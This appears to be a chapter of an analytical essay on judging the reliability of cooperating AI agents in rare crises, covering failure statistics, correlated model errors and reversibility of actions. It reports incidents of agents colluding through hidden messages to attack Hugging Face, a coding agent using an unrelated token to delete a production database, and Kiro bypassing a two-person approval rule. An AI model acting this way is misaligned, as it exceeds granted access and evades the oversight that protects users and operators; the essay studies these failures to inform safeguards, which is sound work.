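A few clean crises can then do a surprising amount. Let *x* be the assessors' doubt, meaning the probability that the agents have some fault that matters in a crisis. If such a fault makes them fail at rate *z*, the chance of failure in the next crisis, after *n* clean ones, is

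*x z* (1 − *z*)^*n* / (1 − *x* + *x* (1 − *z*)^*n*)

Nobody knows *z*, so a cautious assessor uses whichever value makes the result worst.

| Prior confidence that the agents have no such fault | Worst-case chance of failure in the next crisis, before any | After 1 clean crisis | After 10 clean crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 17% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.25% | 0.04% |

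The first crisis that an agent handles without failing is so informative because it rules out agents that always fail. Some serious faults do cause failure every time. Bertolino and Strigini recall that the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, so one realistic test would have revealed it. The Space Shuttle's software was first delivered with a fault that would put its start-up out of sync more than once in a hundred attempts. A fault like that takes longer to find, but testing can still find it in a feasible amount of time.

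Ten crises without a failure cannot, on their own, rule out a failure rate of 26%. Combined with a well-founded prior confidence of 90% that the system is free of faults, they bring the risk in the next crisis below half a percent. Most of that improvement comes from the prior confidence, which ten crises are too few to check. Bertolino and Strigini find high confidence plausible for very simple programs that somebody has examined thoroughly, or for particular failures that a formal proof excludes, such as deadlock, in which each part of a system waits for another. They think that large, complex software has a negligible chance of being free of faults. An agent built on a language model is closer to that kind of software, though a short rule about which agent may write to a shared file might be simple enough to justify high confidence.

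Assessors can't make a modest reliability claim certain by expressing high confidence in a more extreme one. Bishop and colleagues have met the argument in practice that if an expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, everyone can treat a failure rate below one in 1,000 as certain. But if the expert's doubt is *x* and the claimed rate is *y*, the worst-case chance of failure is *x* + *y* − *xy*. With *x* at 1% and *y* at one in 100,000, this is about one in 100, which is ten times worse than the modest claim and comes almost entirely from the expert's doubt. To support one in 1,000 this way, the expert would have to be more than 99.9% confident. Bishop and colleagues remark that the method stays demanding until a long failure-free record supplements the expert's beliefs, but nobody has such a record for a crisis setting.

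All of this also assumes that the agents stay the same and that crises are similar. An assessor can relax both assumptions by giving less weight to old or dissimilar evidence, but must again judge how much less.

### Extrapolating from frequent events to rare ones

Another reply is that a record contains more than a count of failures. An engineer who measures how far a bridge bends under ordinary lorries learns something about how it would handle heavier ones, even if it has never broken. If agents come close to failing more often than they fail, developers can measure how much rarer incidents become as they get closer to failure, and extrapolate to estimate how often agents will fail.

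A company might test a model on a thousand queries before release and then serve billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic-led paper, presents a method for forecasting whether the larger number of queries will produce a behaviour that never appeared in the test, such as giving usable instructions for making a dangerous chemical.

The method used by Jones and colleagues relies on a language model's ability to answer the same query differently each time. A model that refuses a query in testing might still comply once in 10,000 attempts, which would give the query an "elicitation probability" of 0.0001. The researchers estimate this probability for every test query, take the ten highest, and fit a line that they extend to larger numbers of queries. They fit the line to a double logarithm of the probabilities because they found that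 the logarithm of the highest probabilities tends to shrink in size by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of 10^−2, and the riskiest in 100,000 will bring out the behaviour one time in ten. A developer who looked only at the answers to the first thousand queries would probably have seen nothing wrong.

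In one test, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, which matters because a low forecast makes a model seem safer than it is. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking answers under different instructions, but they used only multiple-choice questions, which may be a poor guide to what an agent does.

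Developers could use the same idea to test coordination by running two agents through one scenario a thousand times and recording how often they fail, instead of running it once and recording a pass. A rare combination of ordinary conditions, like the one behind the AWS outage, might appear as a failure in three of the thousand runs. However, Jones and colleagues tested single models, so it is unclear whether failures between agents follow the same curve.

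The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same mix of situations as later use. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and leave changes in the mix to later work. They checked forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in queries, and they warn that a test set may be too small to reach the extreme cases. The method can forecast failures that appear when the number of queries grows but the mix stays the same. If the test scenarios include no floods, however, it forecasts only the worst outcome across many days without floods.

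Extending a curve from mild events to severe ones also requires that the severe ones arise in the same way, which isn't true of failures that begin only past a threshold. Suppose each bridge in the city can carry 2,000 vehicles an hour. If one bridge closes and the next has to carry 1,500, traffic flows, and at 1,900 it is only a little slower. A developer who plotted these delays would see a gently rising line. But if 3,000 vehicles arrive each hour, the queue grows by 1,000 an hour until the agents send traffic elsewhere. Delays measured below 2,000 vehicles an hour would not have shown whether the agents can agree on where to send it.

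## Agents that share a model and meet the same rare situation

If a thousand AI agents are routing vehicles during a flood, their developers can make up for the rarity of floods by counting each agent as a separate test only if the agents fail for separate reasons. The agents may instead fail from a common cause, which is one condition that makes several of them fail together. Engineers know this problem from machinery. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate.

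Agents can come to fail together in three ways:

- *They share a model.* If every routing agent runs on a language model that treats the shortest detour as the best one, they all choose the same bridge.
- *They share an input or an environment.* Agents built on different models may read the same traffic feed. If the feed is ten minutes old and shows the north bridge as empty, they all send their vehicles there.
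- *Behaviour spreads from one to another.* An agent sees other firms' vehicles crossing the north bridge, takes this as a sign that the bridge is open, and follows. Its own vehicles then strengthen the sign for the next agent.

Buying agents from several developers would help with a fault in one model, but not with a stale feed that all the agents share. Even without a shared feed, a crisis tends to give many agents the same input. When a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights, for example, every robotaxi there encounters junctions without working signals within minutes.

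### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand trials

Score each agent 1 if it fails in a crisis and 0 if it doesn't. The correlation *r* between two agents' scores is 0 if knowing one tells us nothing about the other, and 1 if they always match. The average of *n* independent scores, each with variance *σ*², has variance *σ*²/*n*. If every pair of scores has correlation *r*, the variance of the average grows to

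(*σ*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The effective sample size is the number of independent scores that would give an equally precise average:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For a thousand agents and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,000 / 500.5, or about two.

| Correlation between two agents | What 1,000 agents are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 independent trials |
| 0.01 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
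| 1 | 1 |

Adding agents barely helps. As *n* grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/*r*, so a million agents with a correlation of 0.5 are still worth only two. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same ceiling for panels of AI models that judge other models' work. Two independent trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 78%. (The formula describes the precision of an average, so using it for a failure-free record is a rough guide.)

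### Situations that are hard for everyone

Fairly ordinary assumptions produce a correlation close to 0.5. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program, expecting that the versions would seldom fail at the same time. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this was too optimistic, even for teams that never speak to each other.

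Let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails in situation *x*. Two versions chosen independently both fail in that situation with probability *θ*(*x*)². Across all situations that occur in use, they fail together at a rate equal to the mean of *θ*². An engineer who assumes that their failures are independent would instead square the mean of *θ*. The first figure exceeds the second by the variance of *θ*, so if some situations are harder than others, even versions written separately will fail together more often than independence predicts.

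Suppose a routing system fails with probability 0.001 in 99% of situations, and with probability 0.5 in the remaining 1%.

1. Its average failure rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599, or about one demand in 167.
2. If two such systems failed independently, both would fail at a rate of 0.00599², or about one demand in 28,000.
3. In fact they both fail at a rate of 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025, or one demand in 400. That is about 70 times the independent estimate.

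More than 99.9% of these joint failures occur in the rare 1% of situations. The second system is an excellent backup in ordinary situations, where both systems fail together only once in a million demands, but in the rare ones they fail together one time in four. The correlation between their failures is 0.41, so a thousand such systems are equivalent to about 2.4 independent trials.

A majority vote would help little. If the city ran three of these systems and followed whatever two of them agreed on, assuming independent failures would predict one failure in about 9,300 demands. Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives one in 200, hardly better than a single system. More voters would change little, because each still has an even chance of failing in a hard situation. If each were more likely than not to fail there, extra voters would make the result worse.

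If 500 of 1,000 agents fail in one flood, their developers have a precise estimate of *θ* for that flood, but not for the next one.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same mathematics to one AI system that checks another's work. The chance that a fault gets past both is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance between them, which measures how much they tend to fail on the same cases. The covariance can be negative if the checker is strong where the builder is weak. In principle, two systems that work by different methods can then let fewer faults through than if their failures were independent. For example, a conventional program could check a language model's plan against the capacity of each bridge. Ghanem warns that two firms with separate staff, managers and budgets meet the usual standard for independent checking even if both license the same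 model.

### Twenty-seven programs written apart

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for part of a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and produced 27 programs. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

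Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 cases in which two or more failed together. There were 1,255, roughly ten times as many, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes came from misunderstandings. Four students compared angles by comparing their cosines, which is mathematically correct but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because a computer's precision is limited. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The shared faults found in an early analysis all involved programs from both universities, so they didn't come from one lecturer's habits.

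The study used students, short programs and a single problem, and Knight and Leveson say that the result may not generalize. Some advocates of multiple versions attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about their work. Even on their account, the result shows that multiple versions are less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that they are useless.

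Researchers have since repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. Ghanem reports that two repetitions in 2026 found substantial shared failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) finds that groups of three AI-written programs, combined by majority vote, were more reliable on average than single programs. Voting can still improve reliability when programs share failures, though by much less than it would if they failed independently.

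### Errors that language models share

Two companies' agents may run on different models, which would matter a great deal if different models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly, because models also agree when they are both right. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

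Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found the same tendency in a trading task. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and examined the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value couldn't explain. This unexplained part was more strongly correlated between more capable models. Averaging over any number of such models would still leave about half the variance of a single model. They found no significant extra similarity between models from the same provider, but with only 21 pairs they could easily have missed a modest effect.

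Shared errors make polling several models less useful. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

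*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for effective sample size, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, and three people whose errors correlate at 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters.

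*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) calculates that five models' votes on which software packages involve cryptography were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. This figure is less informative than some similar ones because it uses all the votes, not just the mistakes, and five competent models should agree about a package that plainly contains encryption code.

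None of these experiments measured coordination. They show that an agent from a second supplier won't necessarily judge independently of the first, but they can't be used to estimate how strongly the two agents' behavior would correlate in a flood. Developers would need data from many floods to do that.

### Where a shared model matters and where it doesn't

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) found in a simulated stock market that spreading agents over more models, a natural remedy for cities and markets, often doesn't address the cause of the problem.

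In the simulation, AI agents manage portfolios of shares in 20 large American companies, with price movements drawn from real returns between 1990 and 2022. Each agent's view of which shares will do well has one part common to all models, one specific to the provider's model, and one that depends on the client. Many agents also run an automatic risk rule. Half cut their clients' holdings when prices become too volatile, and three in ten halve them after a loss of more than 15%. Sales push prices down, which can trigger further sales.

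Kohli gave the largest provider 80.5% of the clients, matching its share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. The agents' views were then equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients there were. Perfect diversity among providers would raise that number only to 3.5, because the models agree with one another so much.

Yet market-wide selling didn't depend on how concentrated the providers were. Kohli measured the five-day fall caused by the agents that was exceeded only 1% of the time. Dividing the clients equally among ten providers left it unchanged, give or take five percentage points. An agent with a strong view about one share mostly sells another to buy it, so shared views move money around inside the market. The whole market falls when the risk rules react to the same volatility and sell everything at once. Varying the thresholds of those rules,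 spreading large sales over five days and capping the agents' trading under stress cut the fall by 63% together. (Halts and caps on trading belong with safeguards designed in advance.)

The number of providers did matter when something went wrong with one of them. Kohli fed false bad news to a single provider's agents for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When every provider received the same false news, the market fell by 1.2% or 1.3% under both arrangements. Kohli adds that agents with shared views crowd into the same individual stocks, though splitting the clients among ten providers reduced this crowding by at most 5%.

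| What the agents share | Does using more providers help? |
|---|---|
| A fault in one provider's model | Yes, roughly in proportion to the provider's share |
| False news that reaches all of them | No |
| Risk rules that react to the same signal | No |

A city that bought routing agents from ten developers, each using a different model, could have the same problem. If all ten products followed the rule "use the nearest open bridge", they would send vehicles to the same bridge and cause a traffic jam.

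The simulation also suggests that routine operation can give little warning of how agents will affect a crash. Yearly volatility was 19.7% with agents managing 15% of the market, barely above the 19.5% without any agents. But when Kohli replayed the crash of 2020 with agents managing 10% of the market, they deepened the fall in prices by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents did not deepen the lowest point, because they sold early and bought back before it came. The danger was specific to fast crashes, which are rare.

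These results come from one independent researcher's model, in which the agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. It leaves out traders who anticipate the selling and trade against it, which might soften a crash or make it worse. Data on real trading by AI agents don't yet exist at scale, so nobody can check the size of the effects. The problem also isn't purely miscoordination, since each client would gain by selling before the others. The finding about diversity is the most likely to hold up, because changing the agents' model can't remove a cause that lies in the rule or the news.

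### Behaviour that spreads

The agents in Kohli's market influence one another only through prices, but agents that can exchange messages can influence one another more directly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another.

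The agents successfully coordinated their actions when people wanted them kept apart, so this was unwanted coordination rather than miscoordination. The incident is evidence that a large group of agents can change its behaviour together. Some agents reasoned that they should carry on because their peers were already doing it, according to *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) by William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI agents interact.

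Anderson distinguishes this agent-to-agent spread from a second route, in which something in a shared environment, such as a widely used website or a company's code, affects every agent that reads it. The count of 700 can't show how much each cause contributed, because all these agents were also attempting the same kind of test. Anderson points out that an agent would probably have found the messages only if it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents may therefore have shared an inclination to cheat before they saw the example of others. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a lead agent made them more willing to defer to other agents.

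Researchers have not settled how easily such behaviour spreads in general. Anderson cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) that found it easy to contain for now, but suspects that laboratory tests may not reproduce the kind of message that spreads widely. About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join, so even closely related agents don't all act alike. The incident was a single event, so it doesn't establish that such agents join an attack 58% of the time. In another event, the first few messages might have gone unread.

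### When likeness helps

Similarity between agents can also help when they need to make the same choice, as when two drivers meet on a narrow road and must both keep left or both keep right. Agents that share a model may settle on the same convention without discussing it. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They asked 16 language models and 301 people to name, for example, a city or a colour. One group only had to give a valid answer, a second earned a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer, and a third earned one for giving a different answer from their partner's. People were partnered with other people, and models with either a copy of themselves or a different model.

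| Task | Two people gave the same answer | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Copies of the same model were far better than people at matching each other's answers, and different models did well too. When the task was to give different answers, copies still gave the same one in 27% of cases, about seven times as often as people. Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer as its copy 93% of the time even when the instructions rewarded different answers.

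Two copies of a program with no randomness and the same instructions will always make the same choice, so they always succeed when they need to match and always fail when they need to differ. The two Waymo cars at the narrow passage needed one to go and one to wait, but both waited. In the tests that Ballestero and colleagues ran in November 2025, raising the randomness of the models' answers helped them differ but made them worse at matching. Models that reason step by step before answering did better than others at differing, so newer systems may have narrowed the gap since then. The models in these tests also couldn't talk to each other, and a single message could have settled most of the games.

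Similarity between agents can also help or hurt how they respond to information. In the simulated market built by Ross and colleagues, adding language-model traders brought the price closer to the true value as long as their information was accurate, because they all traded in the right direction. When every trader read commentary that wrongly called the share overvalued, the price in a market made up entirely of these models was five to seven times as far from the true value as the price in a market of random traders.

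Sharing a model can also make repairs easier. If every copy has the same fault, developers who find it in one copy can remove it from all of them with one update. A realistic test of a single copy is therefore informative about the whole fleet. This is an advantage over human drivers, who each have different bad habits, but the developers have to find the fault before a crisis occurs.

Routing agents in a flood need both kinds of coordination at once. They should all let ambulances go first but send vehicles to different bridges. Copies of the same model can spread vehicles out by applying one rule to an input that differs between them. For example, the rule could assign each vehicle to the north, middle or south bridge by its registration number, adjusted for what each bridge can carry. Identical agents would be well suited to following such a rule, but it would have to be in place before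 the flood.

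## Irreversible actions between agents

The argument's third premise is that the first severe case may do harm nobody can undo. This is true of the death of a patient whose ambulance was stuck behind a traffic jam, but not of the jam itself, which clears, and the routing agents can follow a better rule the next day. How far the premise applies to other interactions between agents depends on what it takes to correct an action.

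### Reversible, compensable and irreversible

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course partway through a task, divides actions that change the world into three classes:

- *Reversible*: a second action restores the earlier state exactly, as when an agent moves a file and then moves it back.
- *Compensable*: nothing restores the earlier state exactly, but someone can make the harm good while the act stands, as when a traveller cancels a hotel room and pays a fee.
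- *Irreversible*: no such remedy exists, or it costs too much.

An action is irreversible in practice if nobody can undo its effects in time with a reasonable amount of money and effort.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets strict conditions for reversing an action exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever took the action must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. Interactions between agents will often fail the last condition, because one agent usually acts to make another respond.

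The same action can fall into different classes. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts every sent email as irreversible, because the sender's system cannot restore the earlier state on its own. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts a mistaken notification as compensable, because the agent can send a cancellation. If an agent gives a supplier the wrong delivery date, a correction repairs the mistake completely if it arrives before the lorry leaves, but may not if it arrives an hour later. If a message revealed a patient's diagnosis, no correction would help.

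Whether a payment can be reversed depends largely on who must consent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a trade as partially reversible while the cancellation window is open, but a wire transfer as irreversible once the bank releases it. The sender can still ask the recipient to return the money. A supplier who wants further orders probably will, but a thief won't, and a bankrupt firm may be unable to.

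Deleting a backup does almost no harm while the original survives, since the owner can make another copy. If the original later fails, the deletion becomes irreversible, or the owner can make up for it only by typing everything in again.

If operators can destroy a missile in flight, they have until impact to prevent the explosion, so the launch may not be irreversible under every definition. But an adversary who sees the launch may fire back before then, and the operators can't undo that retaliation by destroying their own missile.

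### Steps that are irreversible only together

When the two merging banks move their accounts to a single system, one agent copies the accounts across and another deletes the old ones. The copying agent reports that the migration is complete, but 2% of the accounts failed to copy. The deleting agent trusts the report and clears the old system.

The copying agent could have run the copy again if the old accounts had still been in place, and the deleting agent could have restored the old accounts from the new system if the copy had been complete. After both steps, 2% of the accounts exist nowhere. This is joint irreversibility, in which each agent's ability to undo its step depends on something the other agent removes or fails to provide. A safety check that looks at one action at a time would have allowed both.

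The AWS outage was a milder case of the same pattern. The next plan would probably have corrected the slow program's overwrite if the clean-up had not run at the same moment. Engineers could still restore the addresses by hand.

Undoing a step can also destroy what other agents have done since. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and another writer then added to it. Restoring the saved original erased the second writer's work. A method that merged the versions kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone else to resolve. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created left the database looking as it had at the start, but also deleted a row that someone had added to the table later. These were small tests on artificial files, with the writers taking turns, so they show that the problem can occur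 but not how common it is. When several agents work at once, reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes, and that coordination can also fail.

### How often agents do lasting harm

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by agents that its customers had built on its Claude models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude classified the calls, and about 0.8% of them, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible.

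Most of these actions were presumably intended, since even a correct email to a customer is irreversible. Nearly half of all the calls came from software engineering, so the figure is a poor guide to banks or hospitals. Anthropic also could not tell which actions were only simulated. Because Claude judged each call in isolation, the figure can't account for actions that are irreversible only in combination. Claude might have counted the deletion of the old bank accounts as reversible because a new copy existed.

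The correction loop can work even when irreversible actions are frequent, as long as each does little harm. For example, developers can learn from the first hundred wrong emails an agent sends, even though nobody can recall them. The third premise requires an action that is both irreversible and severely harmful the first time it happens.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into twelve kinds of failure, with some incidents counted under more than one. In 42 incidents, the people affected could not undo the action, correct the outcome or get any meaningful remedy. In 60, somebody could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, and in 54 of those the agent was highly autonomous. One agent was exploring a gym's booking system when it removed another member from a waiting list. Its user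 asked it to put the person back, and it reported that it could not.

Wang and colleagues warn that they counted only public cases, which may over-represent severe failures and miss those that companies caught internally. They also excluded failures that occurred entirely among agents, unless the consequences reached people. Their 42 cases therefore do not measure how often miscoordination does permanent damage.

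### The PocketOS deletion

A case from April 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell which class an action belongs to. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. According to its founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 came across mismatched login details during a routine task. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment. The volume held the live database and the volume's own backups, so the deletion erased both in nine seconds.

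More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, as Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway then restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

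The deletion was therefore compensable, but only because a company other than PocketOS held a copy of the data and was willing to use it. A recovery days later would also have come too late for a rental firm with a customer at the counter on the first day.

This incident involved only one agent, so it was not miscoordination, and it gives little support to the third premise because the data was recovered. It is better evidence that failures get corrected. Railway's website already gave anyone who deleted a volume 48 hours to change their mind, but programs used a different route that deleted volumes immediately. Within days, Railway had extended the 48-hour delay to that route and to the backups.

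### The value of waiting

The deleting agent at the merging banks could have waited and compared the two sets of accounts. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of whether to develop wild land. The owner can preserve the land now and still build on it later, but can't restore it after building. Arrow and Fisher showed that if better information may arrive, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even for someone who cares only about the average result.

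Suppose the copy is complete with probability 0.9. Deleting the old accounts gains 10 in saved storage if the copy is complete and loses 50 if it isn't. The agent can delete now, or it can first find out whether the copy is complete, at a loss of *c*, and delete only if it is.

| Choice | Copy complete (90%) | Copy incomplete (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 10 | −50 | 4 |
| Check first | 10 − *c* | −*c* | 9 − *c* |

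Checking is better as long as *c* is below 5, the average loss it prevents (0.1 × 50). If the check catches only 80% of incomplete copies, the average with checking falls to 8 − *c*, and checking is worth doing only if *c* is below 4.

Most of this value comes from irreversibility. If the agent could undo a mistaken deletion at a loss of 2, deleting at once would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8. A perfect check would add only 0.2, so trial and error would be the sensible policy unless the effort of checking came to less than that.

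Routine experience can hide the value of a check. Suppose the copy is incomplete only once in a thousand migrations, but the loss is then 50,000. Deleting immediately would lose about 40 on average, even though it gains 10 whenever the copy is complete. A developer who watched a hundred migrations would still have a 90% chance of seeing no losses, and might remove the check to save time.

### Keeping an action open to correction

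Engineers have several ways to buy this time. Database designers have used two-phase commit since the 1970s to make several systems change together or not at all. At the merging banks, it would work like this:

1. A coordinating program asks every system involved whether it is ready.
2. Each system prepares its change without making it final, saves enough to survive a crash, locks the records it will change, and answers yes or no. A system that has answered yes must wait for the decision.
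3. If all answer yes, the coordinator records the decision to go ahead and tells everyone to make the changes final. If anyone answers no or fails to answer in time, it tells everyone to cancel.

If the coordinator crashes after the answers come in, a system that answered yes can't go ahead, because another may have answered no, and it can't cancel, because the coordinator may already have told others to proceed. The records stay locked until someone finds out what the coordinator decided. The protocol makes the systems agree but doesn't check whether their answers are correct. A copying agent that mistakes a partial copy for a complete one will answer yes, and the old accounts will be deleted. Each company must also let an outside program lock its records, which competitors may refuse to do.

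Sagas avoid holding locks throughout a long job. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes splitting the job into small transactions, making each one final as it happens, and pairing it with a compensating action. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) use the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a hire car, then sends a confirmation email. If one booking fails, the agent cancels the others in reverse order. It gets the money back for the flight hold and pays a cancellation fee at the hotel, but it cannot recall an email it has already sent.

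Compensation can itself fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that compensation is a separate operation with its own permissions and dependencies, and that it may not reverse every consequence. By the time the agent cancels the room, the hotel may have turned another guest away. An error message doesn't prove that a booking failed, so an agent that tries again may book twice. A language model that has to work out the compensating action itself may invent one that doesn't work. There is still little research on the problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found a mechanism for reversing changes in only 27 of 435 works.

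If nobody can compensate for an action afterwards, the remaining option is to hold it back. Mohammadi and colleagues' software keeps emails and transfers in a queue until the rest of the job is ready to become final. In one test, it stopped all 500 emails that should not have gone out and sent all 500 that should have. With no leaks in 500 attempts, the zero-failure bound puts the leak rate for emails of this kind at no more than 0.6%. In a separate test on simulated shop tasks, where each call had a 30% chance of a deliberate fault, the software finished 57% of tasks cleanly, compared with 0 to 7% for most rival methods. Restoring the agent from saved checkpoints did about as well, at 53%, but it can't recall an email that has already been sent.

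These results depend on correct labels, since the software holds back only what someone has marked as irreversible. People may disagree about the labels. Sufi reviewed a sample of tools from his and Waghmare's draft list, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions. Only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. The prototype that Mohammadi and colleagues tested runs as a single program, and they do not claim that it works across several machines or companies.

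Delayed settlement leaves time between an order and its final effect, as Railway's 48-hour delay now does. This safeguard fails if some route bypasses the delay, as happened at PocketOS, or if nobody notices the mistake in time. For example, the missing 2% of bank accounts might include savings accounts that their owners check only once a year. Another agent may also act on a pending deletion as if it were already complete.

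The simplest safeguard is to ask a person before a destructive step, but this can produce too many requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary agent tasks and found that their rules would have required approval 1,904 times. At that rate, a company that runs 10,000 such tasks a day would get about 16,000 requests a day. Wang and colleagues note that people can start to approve requests without checking them, that an agent can skip the approval step, and that the step may be missing for the one operation that matters. In one incident they describe, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes. It took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

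Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it work without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But they interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. Watching works if a person can react before the damage is done, but the damage at PocketOS took only nine seconds.

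A person who approves the deletion at the banks may be relying on the same false report as the agent. It would be safer for the deleting agent to count the accounts in the new system and compare the balances itself, so that the deletion does not depend on the copying agent's report.

### When delay does the damage

All of these safeguards slow agents down, and in a crisis the delay can cause irreversible harm. Suppose an agent that controls a river gate can save part of a city by flooding farmland downstream, which would destroy the crops. If it waits for the farmers' agents to confirm that everyone has left the fields, people in the city may die.

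In the earlier example, *c* includes the harm from waiting. If *c* is more than 5, acting immediately is better than checking first, and if it is more than 9, checking first is worse than doing nothing. Delay can also reduce what the action achieves. If *c* is zero but the gain shrinks during the wait, checking first is better only if more than 44% of the gain remains (0.9 × 10 × 0.44 ≈ 4, the expected value of acting immediately).

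The objection is right that agents should not always wait when they are unsure. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning favours waiting when it keeps a choice open, but here waiting may itself cause irreversible harm. The agent must then compare two irreversible harms whose probabilities are hard to estimate, because few past floods are informative. Stopping when unsure is a common safe default for robotaxis, but a stopped robotaxi can block an ambulance, and an emergency halt of every agent could cause similar obstruction on a larger scale. Agents also have to coordinate their waiting, or they get stuck like the two Waymo cars at the narrow passage.

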